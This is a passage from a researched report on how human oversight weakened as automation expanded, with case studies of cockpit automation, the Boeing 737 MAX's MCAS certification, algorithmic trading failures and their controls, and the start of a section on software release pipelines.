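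The observers' notes help explain why the problem persisted. When observers rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal during climb or descent, the way the pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of those ratings. Some crews became confused even though they had read out and cross-checked the modes as their procedures required. Cross-checking can confirm that both pilots have read the same label, but it doesn't ensure that either knows what the aircraft will do next. Crews avoided confusion by working out in advance what a selection would make the aircraft do.

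### Changes to displays, training and manual flying

Manufacturers changed some displays after 1996. On some older aircraft, a button lit up when a pilot selected a mode, even if the mode had not engaged. Some newer designs show the selection only on the main flight display, so that pilots look where the active mode appears. Regulators also updated their standards for automatic flight systems and adopted rules on design-related crew error.

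Airlines put more emphasis on modes in training, and some required pilots to call out every mode change. Other airlines found this burdensome and distracting. Several told the PARC/CAST group that they had overemphasized modes, and that their pilots were focusing on them and giving too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

Reducing the number of modes proved much harder. In 2013 the group was still recommending fewer and simpler modes as a long-term goal, 17 years after the FAA team had heard broad agreement that there were too many. The earlier report gives some of the reasons. Manufacturers were reluctant to change designs that had been in use for years, and redesigning and testing flight management computer software is expensive. Removing a mode could also draw objections from airlines that used it, even if only one customer had wanted it when it was added.

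Policy on manual flying has partly reversed. At the time of the crash, Asiana told its pilots to make full use of automation and did not encourage them to fly by hand on passenger flights. The NTSB concluded that with more practice at manual flying, the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. It cited FAA guidance and a then-recent change in US rules that supported regular manual flying. The PARC/CAST group likewise advised airlines to identify suitable occasions for manual flying, and to base their policies on controlling the flight path rather than on using the automation.

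### Accident rates fell as automation grew

The safety record is the strongest evidence against seeing the growth of cockpit automation simply as a decline. The FAA team accepted in 1996 that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. In 2013 the PARC/CAST group described the accident rate as the lowest ever and partly credited automated flight systems. A US safety programme that began in 1998 reported an 83% fall in the fatality rate by 2007. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a US government audit, states that automation has contributed significantly to safety, although airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems instead of flying by hand.

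Other things improved over the same period, including engines, flight simulators and approach procedures, and the accident rate does not show how much each one helped. Some of the most useful additions also took no task away from the pilots. A terrain warning, for example, alerts a crew that the plane is about to hit the ground but leaves the flying to them. The FAA team considered the accident rate too insensitive to show the effect of small changes. An extra descent mode could therefore make flying slightly more dangerous while the overall rate kept falling.

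Pilots also help keep the accident rate low by preventing many problems from turning into accidents. Observers recorded aircraft malfunctions as a threat on 20% of the ordinary flights they watched, and crews dealt with nearly all of them safely. That low rate is good evidence that automating airliners made flying safer overall, but it is no evidence that five descent modes are safer than three.

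### Removing a member of the crew

Aviation has handled crew size differently from the number of autopilot modes. Regulators approve a minimum crew for each type of airliner, so a manufacturer cannot remove a crew member without an explicit decision that the remaining crew can manage.

Many airliners of the 1960s and 1970s carried a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Manufacturers automated much of this work and designed new airliners for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, and in 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member on the new aircraft.

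Even an explicit decision can rest on too narrow a test. In 1996 the FAA team found that crew workload was still the main human consideration in the design rules for airliners. It wanted regulators to also examine whether a design could cause errors or reduce the crew's awareness. Two pilots may have enough time for all their tasks and still misunderstand what the autothrottle is doing.

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, as Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They wrote the report for a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) research project that also studied flights with only one pilot from takeoff to landing. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses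 Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead.

This finding does not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe or settle whether a redesigned cockpit could make up for the missing pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs at stake, but it lists concrete risks, such as fatigue and the sudden illness of the only pilot awake.

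Supporters of the proposal had to show that one pilot would be as safe as two, and the evidence fell short, so EASA could hold it back without proving it dangerous. The proposal also faced a higher standard than the removal of the flight engineer did, because it was compared with today's two-pilot flights, which are much safer than those of 1981.

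## The Boeing 737 MAX: authority that grew after the safety assessment

When the Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017, most of its pilots did not know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated function that could push the nose down without a command from the crew. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A function's authority is how far, how often and in what conditions it may act on the system it controls. Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS about a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, but did not redo the safety assessment.

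Boeing needed MCAS because of the aircraft's engines. To compete with a more efficient Airbus, the company fitted larger engines to the 737, whose wings sit too low for them. Engineers mounted the engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). In a tight, high-speed test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, although US rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and used software instead.

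When a pilot pulls the column back, the elevator, a hinged surface at the rear of the tail, rises and brings the nose up. The larger surface in front of it, the horizontal stabiliser, also tilts, normally so that the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the column. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator, and pulling the column back no longer brings the nose up.

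Most of this history comes from two investigations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was written by the committee's Democratic staff, who had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen interviews. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is narrower and more technical. The review's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents.

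### From fast turns to slow flight

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the extra load felt in a tight turn) were high. Airline flights hardly ever meet these conditions. MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing described this version to Southwest Airlines in 2014, but the airline's pilots did not receive the description.

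Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. On 30 March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that could act at low speeds too. Because an aircraft can approach a stall without any extra G-force, the new version could not require extra G-force before acting. Boeing also raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A larger movement made sense in slow flight, because the same tilt has less effect when the air is moving more slowly over the tail.

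Boeing's managers and engineers knew about both changes, and so did some people at the FAA. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that the US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful. Key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training said they did not know. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the low-speed extension many times. These accounts can both be true, since Boeing could have told the FAA's flight-test staff without telling the people who assessed the aircraft's risks.

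About three hours after the managers' approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He described MCAS as operating only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which fitted the first version much better than the new one. The official agreed, and later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes (Insurance Journal, 2020). The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the new version when he made the request.

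### Dependence on one sensor

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and switched to the other for the next. These sensors are exposed, and the House committee cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged one on a US aircraft.

MCAS already relied on a single sensor before March 2016, but this became more dangerous once the system no longer also required a high G-force to activate. A false reading from the sensor could then set off MCAS in ordinary flight, which the G-force requirement had prevented.

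In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. When another engineer asked about faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing kept the single sensor and did not pass these concerns to the FAA, since no rule specifically required it to. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

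### Acting again after each correction

In a test flight on 13 June 2016, MCAS activated repeatedly, countering a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft during a slow manoeuvre. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor recommended an investigation. A second engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but conceded that a pilot could counter MCAS and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

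At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing staff decided to adjust the angle at which MCAS switched on. They saw no need to redesign it to handle faulty sensors, and planned no extra flight tests. They reasoned that a crew would restore the trim after each activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that this reasoning was in an email and not in the formal certification records.

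Pilots did not learn that MCAS could act repeatedly, because their manuals no longer described it. Boeing had also dropped an early plan for a cockpit light that would show when MCAS had failed to activate, reasoning that an existing warning light already covered this. Pilots would have learned from the light that MCAS existed, though it would not have warned them of a false activation.

### Which safety documents Boeing updated

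The two investigations give different impressions of how well Boeing updated its safety documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced MCAS through revisions of its requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and the reviewers saw no documented analysis of risks or failures for the later versions. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed extension therefore needed no new assessment.

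The House committee reports that Boeing reissued its internal sheet of MCAS requirements in March and July 2016, and twice more after that. Boeing also sent the FAA new editions of two broader safety analyses in November 2016 and January 2017. The FAA had originally kept approval of both analyses for itself but then delegated it to Boeing.

In Boeing's internal sheets, the findings on how quickly pilots react stayed almost word for word the same from 2015 to 2018, although the limit on stabiliser movement had more than quadrupled. The new editions therefore do not show that Boeing repeated the analysis. Most likely, Boeing updated its description of what MCAS did but kept its old judgement of how dangerous the system was. Boeing could not find a record of having given these sheets to the FAA.

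The investigations differ more clearly on whether Boeing considered the new hazards at all. Emails in the House committee's report show engineers discussing both faulty sensors and repeated activation in June 2016, whereas someone who read only the Joint Authorities Technical Review could conclude that Boeing hardly considered the hazards. The committee saw much more of Boeing's internal correspondence, so its report is the better guide to what engineers discussed, though the technical review is more reliable on what reached the formal assessment.

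### Why the old hazard rating no longer fitted

Aircraft designers rate a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. A failure is catastrophic if it would be expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never be enough to cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor.

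Boeing rated the danger of a malfunction lower because it expected pilots to step in quickly. Following FAA guidance for test flights, it allowed one second for a pilot to recognise the problem and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these figures. It also pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, know which fault is coming.

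MCAS tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the effect of the redesign is easy to calculate:

- With the original limit, an activation would reach 0.6 degrees and stop after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was even expected to respond.
- With the new limit, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.
- A pilot who took just over nine seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

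In Boeing's simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, stopped a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the severity rating, since not all pilots would recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing settled on "hazardous", assuming pilots would be trained to recognise the runaway and would work as a team. It never gave the ten-second result to the FAA, and it later removed MCAS from the manuals that might have helped pilots recognise the cause.

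These simulator sessions covered only tight turns, where the first version of MCAS was meant to work. Boeing made the same assumption when it calculated failure probabilities. The probability of a hazardous failure must be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in such extreme conditions only one-thousandth of the time, so a system failure rate of one in 10,000 counted as low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a non-standard use of the one-thousandth figure. The figure also gives no protection against a false activation during an ordinary climb after takeoff.

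Repeated activations undermined the rating further, because several activations are no worse than one only if the pilot fully reverses each of them. In a hypothetical case where the pilot reverses 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree activation, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, the same as after a single uncorrected one.

A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other warnings, which compete for the crew's attention. According to the NTSB, Boeing considered a false activation of MCAS but did not test it together with all these alerts. Boeing's analysis of combined failures had already rated the loss of one sensor plus a false reading from the other as catastrophic, so the company did not update it when it added MCAS and overlooked how dangerous a single false reading had become.

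### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. One sensor was giving a falsely high angle of attack. The control column shook to give a false stall warning, and the displays showed wrong airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, activating more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. In later simulator tests, investigators found that after two activations with no correction, the column was too heavy to move.

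MCAS had also activated on the same aircraft's previous flight, and that crew landed safely. But the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights with a false activation (this one and the two crashes) did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

In the following days, Boeing and the FAA sent instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November. The FAA began to review its certification of MCAS more than two months after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times.

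On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty reading had again triggered MCAS, which activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other aviation authorities had done so.

Both crews still had the formal authority to override MCAS, and the cockpit had switches that cut off the electric motor driving the stabiliser. But a crew that cut the power before restoring the trim had to turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to move as speed increases. The Lion Air pilots were in a worse position than a crew with ordinary mode confusion, because they could not have learned from any label or manual what was moving the stabiliser.

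### How the redesign restored the override

Boeing already had a gentler version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. The version on the redesigned MAX, which the FAA cleared to fly again in November 2020, is closer to the tanker's than to the one on the MAX that first entered service.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
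| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One per flight | Two, compared with each other |
| Activations | Once | Repeated | Once per event |
| Size of the movement | Limited, and easier to counter | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than the pilot can counter with the column |
| If the pilot pulls back | MCAS switches off | MCAS continues | The pilot can hold the nose up |

Each change removes something the pilot previously had to do correctly. MCAS switches off if the two sensors disagree by more than a set amount, so a single faulty sensor no longer forces the crew to counteract MCAS. It can activate only once per event, so it does not undo the pilot's correction. It can move the stabilizer only a limited amount, which gives a crew that has not yet worked out the cause a chance to keep flying by pulling on the column. Boeing also put MCAS back into the manuals, and the FAA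 required simulator training.

When MCAS is switched off, the aircraft handles less smoothly in the situations MCAS was built for. The Joint Authorities Technical Review tried high-speed turns without it in a simulator and noticed nothing unsafe, though its session was limited.

The evidence on how pilots respond to the new version is weaker than it should be. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification. The redesign depends less on quick reactions than the original did, so the weak evidence matters less than it would have in 2016, but recertification still repeated the original mistake of relying on poor evidence about pilots.

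### Decisions without a total

MCAS is only a partial example of oversight lost through small changes. Managers approved the main expansion of its authority at a meeting on a known date, and the fourfold increase in movement was large. Some of the steps were also unsafe by themselves. A careful reviewer could have rejected the reliance on a single sensor without considering the aircraft's whole history.

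Boeing also had a motive to avoid closer scrutiny of MCAS, because it wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The House committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of speed trim, and it could not tell whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. Better disclosure might have prevented the crashes even if each change had still been reviewed separately.

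Nobody formally assessed the combined effect of low-speed operation, the larger movement, the loss of the G-force condition and the repeated activations, which made one another more dangerous. Many of the FAA's documents on the MAX were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the Changed Product Rule, which sets the safety standards for modified aircraft, did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, although Boeing and the FAA had followed it. It also judged that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, a closer study would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

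The FAA had asked Boeing about the combined effect of all the differences between the MAX and the previous 737, because it was concerned that together they might call for more pilot training than Boeing planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing the differences together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, nine weeks before Boeing expanded MCAS. Even a thorough answer in January would have described the old version of MCAS, so the FAA would have had to ask again after the March redesign.

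## Algorithmic trading: when markets became faster than their supervisors

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. A large trading firm's computers send far more orders than people could read, so the firm could not go back to having people check each one. Supervisors now mostly set limits in advance, so oversight can weaken when a limit is missing, badly set or out of date.

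### How people left the order path

On a traditional trading floor, a client telephoned a broker, who passed the order to a floor trader, who agreed a price with another person. Any of them could question an order that looked wrong. Exchanges then introduced electronic order books, which list offers to buy and sell and match them by price and time of arrival. Brokers still entered the orders, but people no longer agreed the price of each trade.

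Brokers also automated the choice of where to send an order and how to divide it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a router that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Someone who had looked at the parent order would not normally see the child orders.

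With direct access, clients send orders to an exchange through their broker's connection. The broker remains responsible for these orders, but its staff no longer handle them. EU rules require the broker to run its own automatic checks on them, separate from any the client runs.

Many algorithms change their own orders as prices and volumes move. Some use machine learning, and firms can retrain them on recent data. Retraining may change how an algorithm trades even though nobody has rewritten its rules, so the version in use may no longer be the one staff approved.

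The SEC acknowledges that automation made trading faster and some of it cheaper. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even if a trader must authorise orders before they leave the firm, because a computer has already set details of the order by the time the trader sees it. It expects some firms to argue otherwise.

### Why supervisors turned to limits

During a malfunction in 2012, the router at the US brokerage Knight Capital produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. In 2010, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had already told Congress that markets needed automatic protections because "sometimes no human interaction occurs" on electronic platforms.

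To set a pre-trade limit, a firm decides in advance how large an order may be, how far its price may be from the market price, or how much of the firm's money may be at risk. A computer then checks each order against those figures. A hard block stops an order that exceeds the limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss.

Like an allow rule for an AI agent, a pre-trade limit approves a whole class of actions in advance. It has advantages over individual approval, since it applies to every order without slowing trading, and staff can choose it without the pressure of a waiting client. But nobody has to look at an order that falls within the limit, and one badly chosen number affects thousands of orders.

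### The May 2010 crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly with SEC staff, focuses on an automated sale by a large investment fund. At 2:32 p.m. the fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same fund, which combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

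Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster while few buyers remained.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and credits it with the rally that followed. The company had an interest in praising its safeguard, but E-Mini prices did stabilise when trading resumed. Many individual shares, which had no equivalent pause, kept falling, and some traded for a penny.

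The fund let a program set the pace of a $4.1 billion sale without instructing it to slow down if prices collapsed. The best time to intervene was before 2:32, when the fund could have given the program a minimum price. Once the program was running, someone had 13 minutes to stop it before the exchange paused trading. How much of the crash the sale caused is still disputed, because outside analysts cannot inspect all the algorithms that were active that day, and many of them were reacting to one another.

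### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 involved Power Peg, a feature that the company had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which now had no working way to stop.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old feature that Knight intended to delete at the same time. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. A staged rollout can expose a fault before it spreads, but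 this one probably revealed little about how the servers would handle the programme's orders, because the programme did not open until 1 August.

From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30 were the best opportunity to intervene, because the fault had not yet produced any unwanted trades.

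After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or give automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

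Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

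Nobody had reviewed how Knight's changes combined. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and that a second check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the incident. A reviewer who read only the new code would have had little reason to look for a seven-year-old fault. The changes did not gradually give the router more permissions, so this is not a simple case of growing autonomy.

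Knight's reviews of its controls were narrow too. Staff listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would stop "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

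### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the timeline.

| Time | What happened | Opportunity to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | Because of staff leave, the desk that monitored internal orders handed over to another desk | The covering desk could watch for alerts |
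| 08:54 | The trader typed 58 million as a number of index units instead of a sum of money | Several fields on the screen showed the true value |
| 08:56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time | The trader could cancel everything, but overrode the soft blocks |
| 08:56 | A final box gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion | The trader could still have stopped, but clicked "OK" |
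| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system generated 284 alerts about large orders | The covering desk did not escalate them |
| 09:07 | The trader saw an unexpected position in a separate risk system | The trader found the error and tried to cancel |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancelled the remaining orders after several attempts | Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emailed the covering desk | The sales had stopped about 20 minutes earlier |

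The one figure that the trader checked looked right by accident. A data feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1 instead of about $7,684 and displayed −58,000,000. The soft block on the order's total value also failed to show that value because market data was missing. To read the rest of the warnings, the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens. Approval fatigue may have contributed, but even an attentive trader would have found the pop-up hard to use.

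Hard blocks worked better, stopping $248 billion of the order. Other controls suspended another $163 billion after it reached the trading system. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

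The most important missing control was a hard block on the order's total value. Citigroup's equivalent New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the company did not add one in London until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident. The New York limit in 2022 was $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order.

Citigroup had also weakened another control, which suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the COVID pandemic, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. This was sensible because ordinary orders would otherwise have set off the control more often, but nobody reviewed the new limit in the following two years. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

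The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority records that supervisors and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the company's controls since 2018. In June 2018 the auditors judged that four of 19 controls in this part of the business were not designed effectively, but reported improvement since earlier audits. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors found over the period. But it tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which might have exposed the gaps between their controls. The two regulators fined the company a total of £61.6 million.

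### Rules on limits, halts and kill functions

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have automatic controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital limits and catch orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

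Knight was already subject to this rule when its router failed. Its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Trading halts protect the market when a firm's own controls fail. The United States already had market-wide halts in May 2010, but the crash did not reach their trigger. Afterwards the SEC worked with the exchanges to add pauses for individual stocks. These first applied after a price move of at least 10% within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Revised market-wide halts took effect in 2013, with triggers at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. A halt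 gives people time to look for a mistake but does not repair the system that made it. Knight's router was sending orders in 154 stocks, so pausing one would have left the others exposed to the faulty orders.

European firms must also have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This lets staff stop an algorithm, but they still have to notice the problem and decide to act. Knight's staff had seen the unwanted position but did not know what was causing it, which made it hard to decide to shut down a major business system. Clear instructions about when to disconnect would have helped them as much as a kill function.

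The same European rules, known as RTS 6, require a firm to retest an algorithm after a material change and to assess all its trading systems and controls every year. The risk management department leads this self-assessment, and senior managers approve it. If the firm has an internal audit department, its auditors also review the assessment.

ESMA's 2026 briefing adds detailed, non-binding guidance. Under it, a block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block. Dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again, and repeated warnings should also alert the people monitoring the trades. ESMA expects firms to compare the total of child orders with the parent order, so that a faulty loop cannot keep trading. This check directly addresses the fault in Knight's router.

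### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and self-assessments had generally improved since a 2018 review. Most firms had a clear definition of a material change. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, and many fully reviewed an established algorithm again before using it in another market.

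Other firms had outdated policies or had not clearly written down what counted as a material change. Some did not tell their boards which algorithms they were using, and some self-assessments left out parts of the rules. At certain firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to ensure they made progress, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

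The review is encouraging evidence that controls exist, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in an emergency, because the FCA looked at only ten firms and relied mainly on self-assessments, other documents and meetings.

The May 2022 crash prompted ESMA and national regulators to study pre-trade controls in 2024, and ESMA's conclusion was more mixed. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but how they set and governed them varied widely and was not always robust.

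FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, also covers the market access rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms had set unreasonable credit and capital limits or had not documented why their limits were reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should record changes to limits during the trading day. Without these records, a later reviewer may be unable to tell a considered increase from one that somebody made under pressure and forgot.

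### Which controls detect gradual growth

Most of these controls are much better at stopping a sudden failure than at showing that a firm has slowly given its algorithms more freedom. The difference depends largely on what each control uses for comparison.

| Control | What it compares | Sudden failure | Gradual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-share pause | The price now and a few minutes ago | Can interrupt it | Misses it |
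| Market-wide halt | The index now and at the previous close | Can interrupt it | Misses it |
| Kill function | Nothing, since a person decides when to use it | Stops it if someone notices | Misses it |
| Hard pre-trade limit | An order or total position and a preset number | Blocks it if the limit covers that fault | Reveals it when trading reaches the limit |
| Retest after a material change | The changed algorithm and its test requirements | May prevent it | Detects it only if someone adds up small changes |
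| Annual self-assessment | The firm's systems and the rules | Too infrequent to stop it | Can detect it if reviewers look for it |

A market-wide halt compares prices with the previous day's close, so an index could fall 6% a day for ten days and lose 46% of its value without reaching the 7% trigger. This daily reset is reasonable for a halt, because prices sometimes should fall and regulators want to interrupt panic rather than fix share prices, but it would be a poor way to supervise an algorithm's authority.

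The baseline of the European capacity test also moves, because a firm must show that its systems can handle twice their highest volume of the previous six months. A firm whose volume grew by 40% every six months could pass each test by adding computers. After two years it would trade almost four times as much, and the test would not show whether the firm's staff could still monitor that trading.

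In its guidance on retesting, ESMA warns that small adjustments could accumulate, if nobody checks them, into a material change that the firm has never tested. This is the clearest warning about cumulative change in these trading rules, but ESMA leaves firms to work out how to add up the adjustments.

Hard limits give a simpler warning because they stay fixed while trading grows. Once ordinary orders start to hit a limit, someone has to decide whether to raise it, and ESMA wants the risk and compliance departments to take part. It also expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to review the levels periodically. The protection fails if staff raise a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, or raise it for an emergency and never lower it again. Citigroup increased its price-move limit in 2020 and did not return it to 5% until four days after the 2022 crash. An expiry date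 on the increase would have forced someone to make that decision earlier.

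## Software releases: from manual approval to automatic deployment

Software companies have gone further than aircraft makers or banks in removing human approval from routine changes. A team that once released a new version twice a year may now release several a day. Companies made much of this shift deliberately, and there is evidence that some of the approvals they removed had prevented few failures. But exempting routine changes from the usual precautions contributed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when millions of computers crashed.

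A change reaches users through a release pipeline, which typically has five steps:

1. Code review: a colleague reads the change and either asks for corrections or accepts it into the shared code.
2. Automated tests: a server builds the program and runs it through prepared checks. A failed check blocks the change.
3. Approval: someone authorises the release. In many large organisations this is a change advisory board, a committee that includes people from outside the team.
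4. Deployment: the company installs the new version on its servers or its customers' devices.
5. Rollback: if the new version misbehaves, the company restores the old one.

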